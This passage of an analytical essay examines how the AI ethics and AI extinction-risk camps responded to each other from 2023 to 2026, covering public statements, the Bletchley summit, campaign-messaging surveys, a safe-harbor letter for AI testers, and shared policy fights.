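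Bender replied the same day. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she wrote that "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. She called the statement a "media stunt" in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, where Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, described it as misdirection that suited the signatories' business model. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." In their quoted remarks, none of the three addressed the center's line about existing harms. They had little reason to, since the executives had signed the 22-word statement, not the press release.

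Lazar, Narayanan and the programmer Jeremy Howard were more measured in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it. The center could have answered this objection by adding a clause about the power of AI companies, but Altman might then have declined to sign.

That August, Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped write the statement and collect signatures, went further. They argued in Time that present harms and extinction risk share two root causes. The first is that developers can't make AI systems do exactly what they intend. They cited a health program meant to direct care to the neediest patients, which used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. The second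 cause is competition with little accountability. They cited the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and drove them into poverty.

Ethics scholars could accept the health example but dispute the essay's explanation of it, because somebody chose spending as the measure, and spending was unequal before any software existed. An explanation based on that existing inequality is closer to what Gebru and Bender had argued for years. Their remedies also overlap with those of Brauner and Chan, who wanted independent audits, public control over data and computing power, and much more public money for research outside industry. Brauner and Chan noted that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition, but did not name Buolamwini or Gebru, who conducted the best-known one. There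 is no known reply to the essay from a leading ethics scholar.

The Center for AI Safety itself went further in a one-page document, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. The document is undated, but it describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal, so it must predate the act's passage in 2024. The center endorsed three measures, the first two from an AI Now brief that Gebru had backed. The first would stop developers of general-purpose AI from using a standard legal disclaimer to pass all liability on to their customers. The second would have regulators oversee such systems throughout development, including the choice of training data. The third was the AI Act's requirement that people be able to override high-risk systems.

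The center's document was a much better gesture than the pause letter's footnote. It named AI Now, quoted it accurately and supported what it had asked for. The center was also open about its reasons. It wrote that scrutiny of training data could help combat bias and prevent companies from profiting from other people's work without paying them, and could also slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research." But the center chose only measures that it already thought would promote AI safety, so the endorsement required no concession. The document also makes no demand on behalf of data workers.

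AI Now does not appear to have answered. It had reason to be wary, because Myers West had said in March that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). The center was now asking for some of that regulation.

### Hinton's comparison

On May 2, 2023, soon after Hinton left Google, Jake Tapper of CNN asked him whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that they had "rather different concerns from mine" and that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company, according to CNN's transcript (2023). He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

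Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that it was a privilege to jump past discrimination, hateful language and nonconsensual pornography. She said Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off." In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" and said she heard his remark as "Those aren't existential to me."

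In their glossary, Bristow and colleagues explain that people in AI safety use "existential" for the risk of human extinction, while people in AI ethics also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. In Hinton's sense, the comparison is hard to deny, because the death of everyone would be worse than any number of wrongful arrests. Gebru disagrees with him about how likely extinction is. But Tapper had asked Hinton about loyalty, and Hinton responded by ranking the harms by severity.

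Whittaker, who had organized Google employees against a Pentagon contract, also complained that she did not see Hinton at the rallies or see him show solidarity when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. In her view, people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and colleagues who stay silent during a firing tacitly endorse a workplace that punishes dissent. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, who is Yoshua Bengio's brother, did support her publicly. He wrote in 2020 that he stood by her, and he left Google the following spring.

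Extinction-risk advocates later needed the protection that Whittaker had in mind, since some of the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024 were worried about catastrophe.

In August, Hinton explained himself in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a reprint from the American edition. He said he had not interacted with Gebru at Google and had not commented on her firing because colleagues he trusted held conflicting views of it. He still thought a machine takeover was the more serious threat to humanity, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently." The magazine described him as "more concerned about his hypothetical than the present reality."

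That summary is unfair, because Hinton had just called the present problem urgent. But in the published remarks he did not say he regretted his silence or offer to do anything about bias himself. In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury, who had spoken out about Gebru's treatment and later led an ethics team at Twitter, said that "Doomer" types tend to be wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality. This may help explain why they overlook some harms, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the risk of extinction.

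### The Bletchley Park summit

On October 30, 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organizations and individuals protested against it in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla, AI Now, and American and European trade union federations among the signatories. They complained of a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote dangers and let the companies that build AI systems shape the rules. They wanted the summit to consider people who lose a job because of an algorithm or get an unfair loan assessment because of their postcode.

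The letter's signatories also wanted "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm. The full text, which the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, also published, describes civil society's involvement as "selective and limited." That was accurate, since AI Now and Mozilla, which both signed the letter, were on the government's list of attendees. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that unions had been denied proper representation and that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only ones to shape AI's future. A few invitations did not satisfy people who had asked for equal standing, and the summit's agenda was already fixed.

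The signatories wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks," so they did not reject work on future risks altogether. That claim is close to Brauner and Chan's argument about root causes. Amnesty International UK was less conciliatory in its own statement, warning that the summit's commitments must not focus on "alarmist narratives."

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke in London on the summit's first day. A White House official told reporters that one of her three goals was to define AI safety, according to a press pool note preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023). In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose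 abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety must cover the full range of threats, to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole.

Whittaker had used the same argument against Hinton six months earlier. The example of the young father may also have come from an ethics scholar. Rolling Stone India reports that Buolamwini told President Biden at a closed meeting that summer about Robert Williams, a Black man wrongly arrested by Detroit police in 2020 after a false match. Harris named nobody, and other men have had similar experiences. But if Williams was the source, Buolamwini's meeting with Biden helped change how the White House defined AI safety.

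There seems to be no record of a prominent ethics scholar responding directly to Harris's speech. The closest is Narayanan's later favorable mention of Biden's executive order, which was issued two days before the speech and gave Harris policy to support what she said. But Harris was a politician, not an extinction-risk advocate, so she gave up nothing by widening the definition.

### Bias and labor in the International AI Safety Reports

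The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, fears that AI could cause human extinction. The first full edition, which appeared in January 2025, gives bias its own section and also covers labor markets, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. Its writers included people with a background in the ethics camp's subjects, such as Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, and Hoda Heidari, who studies algorithmic fairness.

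Some of the report's choices would still bother the critics. It lists bias under "malfunctions," next to loss of control. A hiring program that learns from past decisions and rejects women is arguably working as built, and calling this a malfunction makes it sound like an accident. The section on labor is mostly about jobs that AI may eliminate, not the wages of people who label training data. The second edition, published in February 2026, narrowed its scope to emerging risks, keeping a section on labor markets but dropping the one on bias.

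Gebru, Bender and their co-authors do not seem to have commented publicly on how either edition treats these subjects. The second edition gives them more reason to worry, because it shows that a report's writers can include bias one year and drop it the next. A permanent say in the report's scope would help the scholars more than a chapter would.

### Credit, influence, money and cost

The grievances that Bristow and colleagues collected help explain the reception. They report that people in AI safety have dismissed concerns about bias as politically one-sided "pet issues" or mere arguments about status, and that some gloated about the press attention their own ideas were getting. Bristow and colleagues withheld the source of the "pet issues" remark to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check who made it or how common the attitude was. But a scholar who had heard such remarks would naturally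 have them in mind when reading a polite sentence in a press release.

Earlier work received uneven credit in these gestures. The Center for AI Safety named AI Now, but Brauner and Chan praised audits without naming an auditor. Scholars who lost jobs over this work, or struggled for years to get funding for it, may take such an omission personally. Being named also has practical value, because journalists and officials look for experts among the names they see and can invite the people cited.

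The Bletchley protesters mainly demanded influence over the agenda. Nobody who gestured toward bias and labor harms offered the critics equal influence, although Kapoor and Heidari gained some through the International AI Safety Report.

None of the gestures came with funding, and ethics scholars resent the safety camp's wealth. Yet Gebru doubts METR's independence because effective altruists fund it, so she would have trouble defending her own independence if she took a large grant from the same donors. Brauner and Chan's call for public funding avoids this problem, since neither camp's donors would choose the recipients.

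Hinton's case shows most clearly how trust in a gesture depends on what the person making it risks. Defending Gebru in 2020 would have put him in conflict with his employer, but by 2023 he could praise her work without that risk. Bristow and colleagues describe another concession that some ethics scholars want, which would put those making it at a political disadvantage. These scholars would like people in AI safety to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, and thus partly enables the harm those companies do, even if the risk is real. None of the gestures from 2023 included this admission. Brauner and Chan mentioned the suspicion of an industry ploy but rejected it, and Hinton told Tapper that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

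Bristow and colleagues report that extinction-risk advocates also have complaints: critics dismiss their concerns with pejoratives, such as calling them a fetish or a religion, and punish good-faith efforts to raise them. Some ethics scholars also object to bridging the divide at all, though Bristow and colleagues believe they are a minority. Advocates have little incentive to keep making concessions if they get the same scornful reply either way.

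Hardly any gesture combined credit, influence and a real sacrifice, so nobody knows how the scholars would have received one that did. The few cases also differ in too many ways to show which of the three matters most.

### Campaigning on jobs and children

In November 2025, four campaigners and researchers proposed centering public campaigns about AI on present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They write as members of the AI safety community, telling fellow members that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger."

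Trippenbach and colleagues think most people react differently, for three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI hard to imagine, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

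Their evidence from Google searches is suggestive at best. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, then rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family sued over his death. They concede that search data can't show whether people would vote or protest.

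Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Fifty-seven percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health among the world's problems. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a larger set of pressures that make life less secure.

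Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages might move people to act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Participants saw each message a little more than three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale would let them rate everything as important. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

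| Theme | Result in the whole sample | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | Especially strong among people 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent from message to message | Stronger among women and people 65 and over; second among non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Stronger among Trump voters and the oldest participants |
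| Inequality | Often chosen as least persuasive | Strongest theme among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Often chosen as least persuasive | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk was clearly a weak theme, but the abstract's claim that it came last in every demographic group is slightly exaggerated. It came second to last in some groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

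The scores are relative, however. Messages about jobs scored higher than messages about extinction, but this doesn't show that either would get anyone to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One unsuccessful line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

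People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children might therefore be more useful to a campaign, even though they scored lower.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used the five-country survey to identify two groups for campaigners to approach first. They statistically clustered respondents into twenty segments by their answers to fifteen polarizing questions. "Tech-Positive Urbanites," about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly but fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians," about 31 million, tend to be older, richer and socially progressive, and worry about what AI will do to society. Both groups are unusually likely to take part in civic action.

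The last step in the argument is what they call "policy demand." If enough people are angry about chatbots that harm children, legislators may require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could later be used against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became one agenda. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, and that the industry might portray the whole campaign as a moral panic.

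### Appropriation or coalition politics

Trippenbach and colleagues openly treat present harms as a means to an end. This seems to fit the definition of appropriation, but much of ordinary politics works the same way. Suppose a climate group wants to close a coal plant and finds that the neighbors care more about their children's asthma than about carbon dioxide. It campaigns on asthma, and if the plant closes, the children breathe better whatever the group's motive was. The group's interests diverge from the parents' if the plant's owner offers filters that remove the soot but not the carbon dioxide. If the group fights the filters, or loses interest once the parents have them, it was using the parents, but if it helps to get the filters and then keeps campaigning, it was in a coalition with them.

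Age limits on chatbots resemble those filters. Trippenbach and colleagues call such measures "shallow" because they do nothing to build the government's capacity to deal with larger risks, and warn that these measures may pacify the public. A bereaved parent may want such a measure. Trippenbach and colleagues do not say that campaigners should oppose it, only that they should not stop there, so campaigners could still form a coalition with parents. Safety tests and liability would also help families directly.

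Jobs are a harder case for them because none of the rules they list would save anyone's job. An employer could still replace half its staff with a system that an audit had found safe. A campaign that recruits people through fear of unemployment and then asks for audits would be appropriation, unless it also fought for something like retraining, stronger unions or limits on layoffs.

Workers and parents would then have better grounds for complaint than ethics scholars. Bias, the scholars' best-known subject, was not among the six themes, and the paper mentions it as something that may seem "abstract and far removed" from daily life. Its discussion of labor concerns voters' own jobs, not the pay of content moderators in Nairobi. The paper cites nothing by Gebru, Bender or Buolamwini. If campaigners followed it closely, they might take up present harms but leave out the ones ethics scholars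 study. No prominent ethics scholar is known to have responded to the paper.

To tell appropriation from coalition, it would help to know whether a campaign's organizers disclose to recruits that their main concern is extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to read it. It would also help to know whether workers and parents can change the campaign's demands, and whether the organizers spend money on a bill that would help only those groups. A campaign could do well on some of these tests and badly on others, in which case it would be both appropriation and coalition.

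### The word "safety"

When Harris redefined AI safety in London, she joined an argument over who may use the term. Ethics scholars object that a narrow meaning can hide structural harm. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique by Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, distinguishes several meanings of "safety". A system might be safe because it works as expected, which is ordinary quality control, or because hackers can't make it misbehave, which is ordinary security, but a system that is safe in both senses can still discriminate.

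His example is a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to her race or gender. If the system gives no reasons, she can't tell what happened, but the burden of proving it falls on her. He concludes that safety without transparency protects people only from harms they can see. He wants developers to disclose their code and training data, the system's objectives, and the justification for each decision. Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government, but he considers this requirement inadequate. He fears that predictive policing and software that keeps gig workers' wages low could acquire "a veneer of safety."

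The argument about the job applicant is sound, but his evidence that the word has already changed the law is weak. He notes that the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, while a December 2023 press release referred to making AI safe. The same press release also promised respect for fundamental rights, and the wording of an announcement reveals little about what a law requires.

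Extinction-risk advocates make nearly the opposite complaint. Companies and governments began to apply "AI safety" to problems such as chatbots using slurs or giving bad advice, and some advocates felt that others had taken their term. The same happened to "alignment," which many of them preferred, once companies used it for training chatbots to be helpful and polite. Around 2022, Yudkowsky and others began to write "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, a term too clumsy and specific to be useful in marketing.

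People who warn of extinction have a weak claim that the word "safety" was theirs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote and that did much to establish the field, dealt with accidents as modest as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. But they are right that the broad meaning can mislead. If a company announced great progress in safety because its chatbot no longer insulted people, the public might think the company was closer to controlling a superintelligent system.

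Deepak P. and Yudkowsky have a similar worry, that a company will pass an easier test and advertise the result as safety in general. Developers could reduce the confusion by saying what they tested for, such as hacking or discrimination in hiring, and what they did not. Bristow and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that people can share a vague concept, such as justice, while disagreeing about particular conceptions of it. The two camps could likewise agree that AI should be safe and argue openly about what that involves.

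Britain has meanwhile dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. Four months later, the Trump administration did the same, renaming the American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

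## Where the two camps worked together

Since 2020, researchers and campaigners from the two camps have written papers, signed letters and opposed legislation together, even though they disagree about what "safety" means. They have cooperated most easily on narrow demands that each side could support for its own reasons. The best-known AI ethics scholars have mostly stayed out of campaigns about superintelligence.

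### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed these to 6,442 about AI ethics or AI safety. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one camp. Judging by the study's other figures, the share would have been about half if researchers had ignored the camps when choosing collaborators.

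Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by vocabulary. They drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking," and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights." They then used a language model to remove the many matching papers that were mainly about something else. Each remaining paper's score was the number of safety terms divided by the number of all matching terms, so scores ran from 0 for papers with only ethics terms to 1 for papers with only safety terms. They labeled authors based on the scores of their papers.

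| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Few papers use both camps' vocabularies, but half of the authors who published more than once have used both. This suggests that the camps are not completely separate.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Co-authors share their paper's score, which pulls them toward the same label. An author with only safety papers can't have written with an author who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to score both 1 and 0. So every collaboration across the divide must involve someone with a mixed record whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, and they don't explain how. Their check against randomly shuffled labels doesn't solve this problem, because random labels have no connection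 with who wrote what.

Their abstract adds that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join the two camps. With the ethics and safety labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers write with a great many others, whichever field they work in.

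Another of their measures shows less division between the camps. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs within safety and 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Even a perfect count of co-authors could not show why people work apart. An engineer who studies jailbreaks and a sociologist who studies hiring software attend different conferences, apply to different funders and have different skills, so they might never write a paper together even if they admired each other's work. To detect hostility, researchers would have to ask them, or compare them with people in two equally distant fields who have no quarrel. Many people in the study's safety group also work on ordinary reliability and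 may not expect extinction.

Roytburg and Miller are also wrong that the two communities showed "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium," by which they presumably mean the pause letter. Some ethics scholars signed the letter, but the four who wrote the first paper it cites rejected it within days.

### The right to test AI systems

The two camps have cooperated better on the more practical matter of protecting outsiders who test AI systems. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for this protection. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this testing. A researcher who got a chatbot to produce racist text, or instructions for a weapon, could lose her account or face a lawsuit.

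*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which the letter's organizers wrote to accompany it, explains how such rules discourage honest testing. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) The organizers wanted companies to promise not to sue people who tested in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The first promise is worth little without the second, because a company could still end a study by closing the tester's account.

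Narayanan and Kapoor helped write the letter. Other signers from the ethics side included Deborah Raji, who had audited commercial facial recognition with Buolamwini, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who studies algorithmic fairness. Alexander Robey and Patrick Chao, who study ways around the safeguards of language models, co-wrote the paper from the safety side. Because Robey and Chao are technical researchers rather than campaigners, the ethics scholars were cooperating more with AI safety as a research field than with extinction-risk advocates.

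In a blog post about the letter, Longpre and colleagues credited the Algorithmic Justice League with earlier proposing legal protection for outside auditors. Their reading list includes *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 proposal for dealing with severe risks from the most capable models. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance co-wrote the letter. The alliance also drew on the league's work in its *Safe Harbor Letter*, and thought that voluntary protections could help organizations learn to act on reports of harm.

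The results were modest. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." The second phrase revives the dispute over the word "safety," since a company could decide that an audit for racial bias doesn't count. Researchers had also asked the US government for an exemption from a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. The government refused in October 2024, saying the obstacles to research came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

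### A letter about bias

Extinction-risk advocates have seldom joined campaigns on the ethics scholars' own subject, but Yoshua Bengio signed *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* along with Gebru, Hanna, Buolamwini and more than 200 others. So did Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, a program for people who want to work in AI safety. The signatories affirmed that AI can worsen discrimination and urged governments not to discard a decade of policy against it. The letter is undated but cites the first International AI Safety Report, so it dates from 2025 or later.

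The letter doesn't mention extinction, so Gebru and Hanna signed it without endorsing anything they reject, while Bengio's signature supported their cause. In the pause letter, extinction-risk advocates had used the scholars' names to support their own cause. Still, signing a letter takes little effort, and the report that Bengio chairs dropped its section on bias in February 2026.

### Opposition to overriding state laws

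Both camps opposed the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against it that May, and the Future of Life Institute also fought it. Both had reason to oppose the ban because it would have blocked Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination as well as the catastrophic-risk bills then pending in California and New York.

Encode, a youth-led group that also campaigned against the ban, has worked on both sets of issues. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks from AI that Newsom vetoed. Signers of an earlier Encode letter included Hendrycks, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology who has long mocked fears of superintelligence.

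The two camps seem to have opposed the ban more in parallel than jointly, and they can't take most of the credit for the Senate's decision to remove it. Forty state attorneys general had objected to the ban, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the move to strike it, was worried about children and musicians.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticized Colorado's discrimination law by name. Two months later the Future of Life Institute started a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules.

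A federal bill that set strict rules against AI catastrophe but overrode state laws on bias would be a harder test of this alliance. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could consider that a good trade. Ethics scholars would lose Colorado's law and get rules against a danger most of them don't believe in. Extinction-risk advocates who opposed the bill would be giving up something they badly want for the scholars' sake, which none of their gestures has yet required.

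### The statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further than asking for a pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute later counted 71,390 signatures.

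*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the notable signers. They include the extinction-risk advocates Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The signers closest to the AI ethics camp are Acemoglu, an economist of automation who had also signed the pause letter, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology and advises the Vatican on AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson are also listed. The list does not include any of the four Stochastic Parrots authors, or Hanna, Buolamwini or Whittaker.

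The superintelligence statement avoided one of the ethics scholars' main complaints about the 2023 extinction statement, which was that AI executives had signed it. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign and that none did. According to Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the most prominent early critics were Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan, who were not ethics scholars but had both worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. Ball feared that enforcing the proposed ban would require a world body with far too much power.

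Gebru, Bender and their allies do not seem to have said publicly why they stayed away from this statement, but Bender and Hanna explained their general objections in their May 2026 episode about Sanders's panel. Bender said she expects that nobody will ever build superintelligence. On that view, a ban would sacrifice nothing, but anyone who asks for one tells the public that the danger is real. She and her co-authors had objected to the pause letter for much the same reason.

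Bender also disliked an AI treaty modeled on nuclear arms control. Nuclear treaties bind governments to limit their own weapons, she argued, whereas under an AI treaty they would be promising what private companies will do. This objection is weak because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and private companies made nearly all of those chemicals.

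Their guest, Maréchal, objected to the alliance itself. She said too many progressives in Washington were falling for the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy" is a friend, partly because effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. When Tegmark boasted on the recording of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition," all three were appalled. Maréchal sees much of technology policy as a struggle between democracy and fascism, so in her view a coalition that includes Bannon can hardly be on the side of democracy.

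Hanna added that existential risk takes "all the other oxygen out of the room," and blamed SB 1047 for shutting out California policy on discrimination, labor, copyright and data transparency. She is at most partly right. A bill against algorithmic discrimination did fail in the same 2024 session, though business groups had fought it. But Newsom signed a law that year requiring generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, the kind of disclosure the Stochastic Parrots authors had asked for in 2023.

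### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

The best-known proposal for common ground, *Bridging the Gap* (2021), predates the public dispute. In it, the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement." Sunstein had noticed that judges with incompatible theories of law can often agree on how to decide a case. Similarly, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights, though Catholics, liberals and communists disagreed about where rights come from.

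Stix and Maas thought that people worried about near-term harms and people worried about long-term harms could support the same AI laws while continuing to disagree. For example, both might want to protect public debate from manipulation by AI. One person may be worried about the next election, and another that a society that can't agree on facts couldn't control more powerful AI later.

The testing letter fits this description well, because someone looking for racial bias and someone looking for hacking ability both need an account that the company won't close, and neither has to think the other's work is important. Roytburg and Miller suggest something similar for research, such as a shared test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly.

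Maréchal has heard this argument from colleagues at progressive nonprofits, who tell her that the policies that would reduce discrimination would also reduce existential risk. She answers that this is impossible because "the X-risk thing is made up." But her answer overlooks that partners in an incompletely theorized agreement needn't accept each other's reasons. If existential risk is imaginary, a law against biased hiring software can't reduce it, but the law would still help job applicants, and votes from people who mistakenly think it reduces existential risk would still help pass it.

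The worry that such agreements fail in practice is harder to answer. Suppose both camps help create an agency to audit AI systems, and it has the budget for ten audits a year. Somebody has to decide how many will look for discrimination and how many for dangerous abilities, so the partners' different reasons for wanting audits, which they had set aside, will matter again. The side with more money and better contacts in government will probably have more influence. Legislators could reduce the problem by writing a minimum share for each kind of audit into the law.

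Campaigns publish reasons for their demands, even when laws don't. The institute introduced the short superintelligence statement with a paragraph about losses of freedom, civil liberties and control, and about potential extinction. A scholar could agree with the entire demand and still not want her name under that paragraph.

### Present harms that add up to catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to bring the two camps' reasons closer together. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms that interact. Manipulation erodes trust, surveillance weakens political opposition, lost jobs destabilize the economy, and insecure software exposes power grids. No single harm would end civilization,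 but together they may leave it so fragile that it collapses permanently after a shock it would once have survived, such as a large cyberattack.

This argument doesn't require superintelligence, so Bender could accept it without changing her mind about what machines can do. It also gives people who warn of extinction a reason of their own to act on present harms. Dori-Hacohen had made a similar argument before the pause letter cited her.

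An extinction-risk advocate can object that collapse is not extinction. Societies have survived plague, famine and world war, so Kasirzadeh has to explain why people could not also rebuild after the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Nobody knows where the threshold for collapse lies, or whether there is one. Almost any harm might contribute to a future collapse, so the argument is little help in deciding which harms to deal with first.

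Ethics scholars have a different reason for caution. If present harms matter because they make society fragile, the ones that make it most fragile should come first. A false match that sends one innocent man to jail probably does nothing to make civilization collapse, and discrimination against a small minority can last for generations in a very stable country. A government that judged harms only by their contribution to collapse would give such cases low priority, and might tolerate some injustice that kept the peace.

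Kasirzadeh doesn't say that present harms matter only because they could become dangerous together. One can hold that a wrongful arrest is bad in itself and also that many such wrongs add up to a larger danger. In that form, her argument joins the two agendas. But a funder that adopted it in order to prevent existential catastrophe, its stated purpose, would more likely absorb the ethics agenda into its own, because it would pay for work on bias only as far as the bias seemed to threaten civilization. One test is whether the funder still supports work on a harm after concluding that it poses no larger threat.

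### Gamson's two questions

Gamson asked whether a challenging group won acceptance and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Ethics scholars clearly won acceptance with the testing letter, since they were partners from the start and helped write it and set its terms. The people they spoke for gained only some advantages. OpenAI gave independent auditors some protection, which the Algorithmic Justice League had wanted for them, but other companies promised less and the copyright exemption failed. The companies thus granted, on a small scale, what Gamson called a full response.

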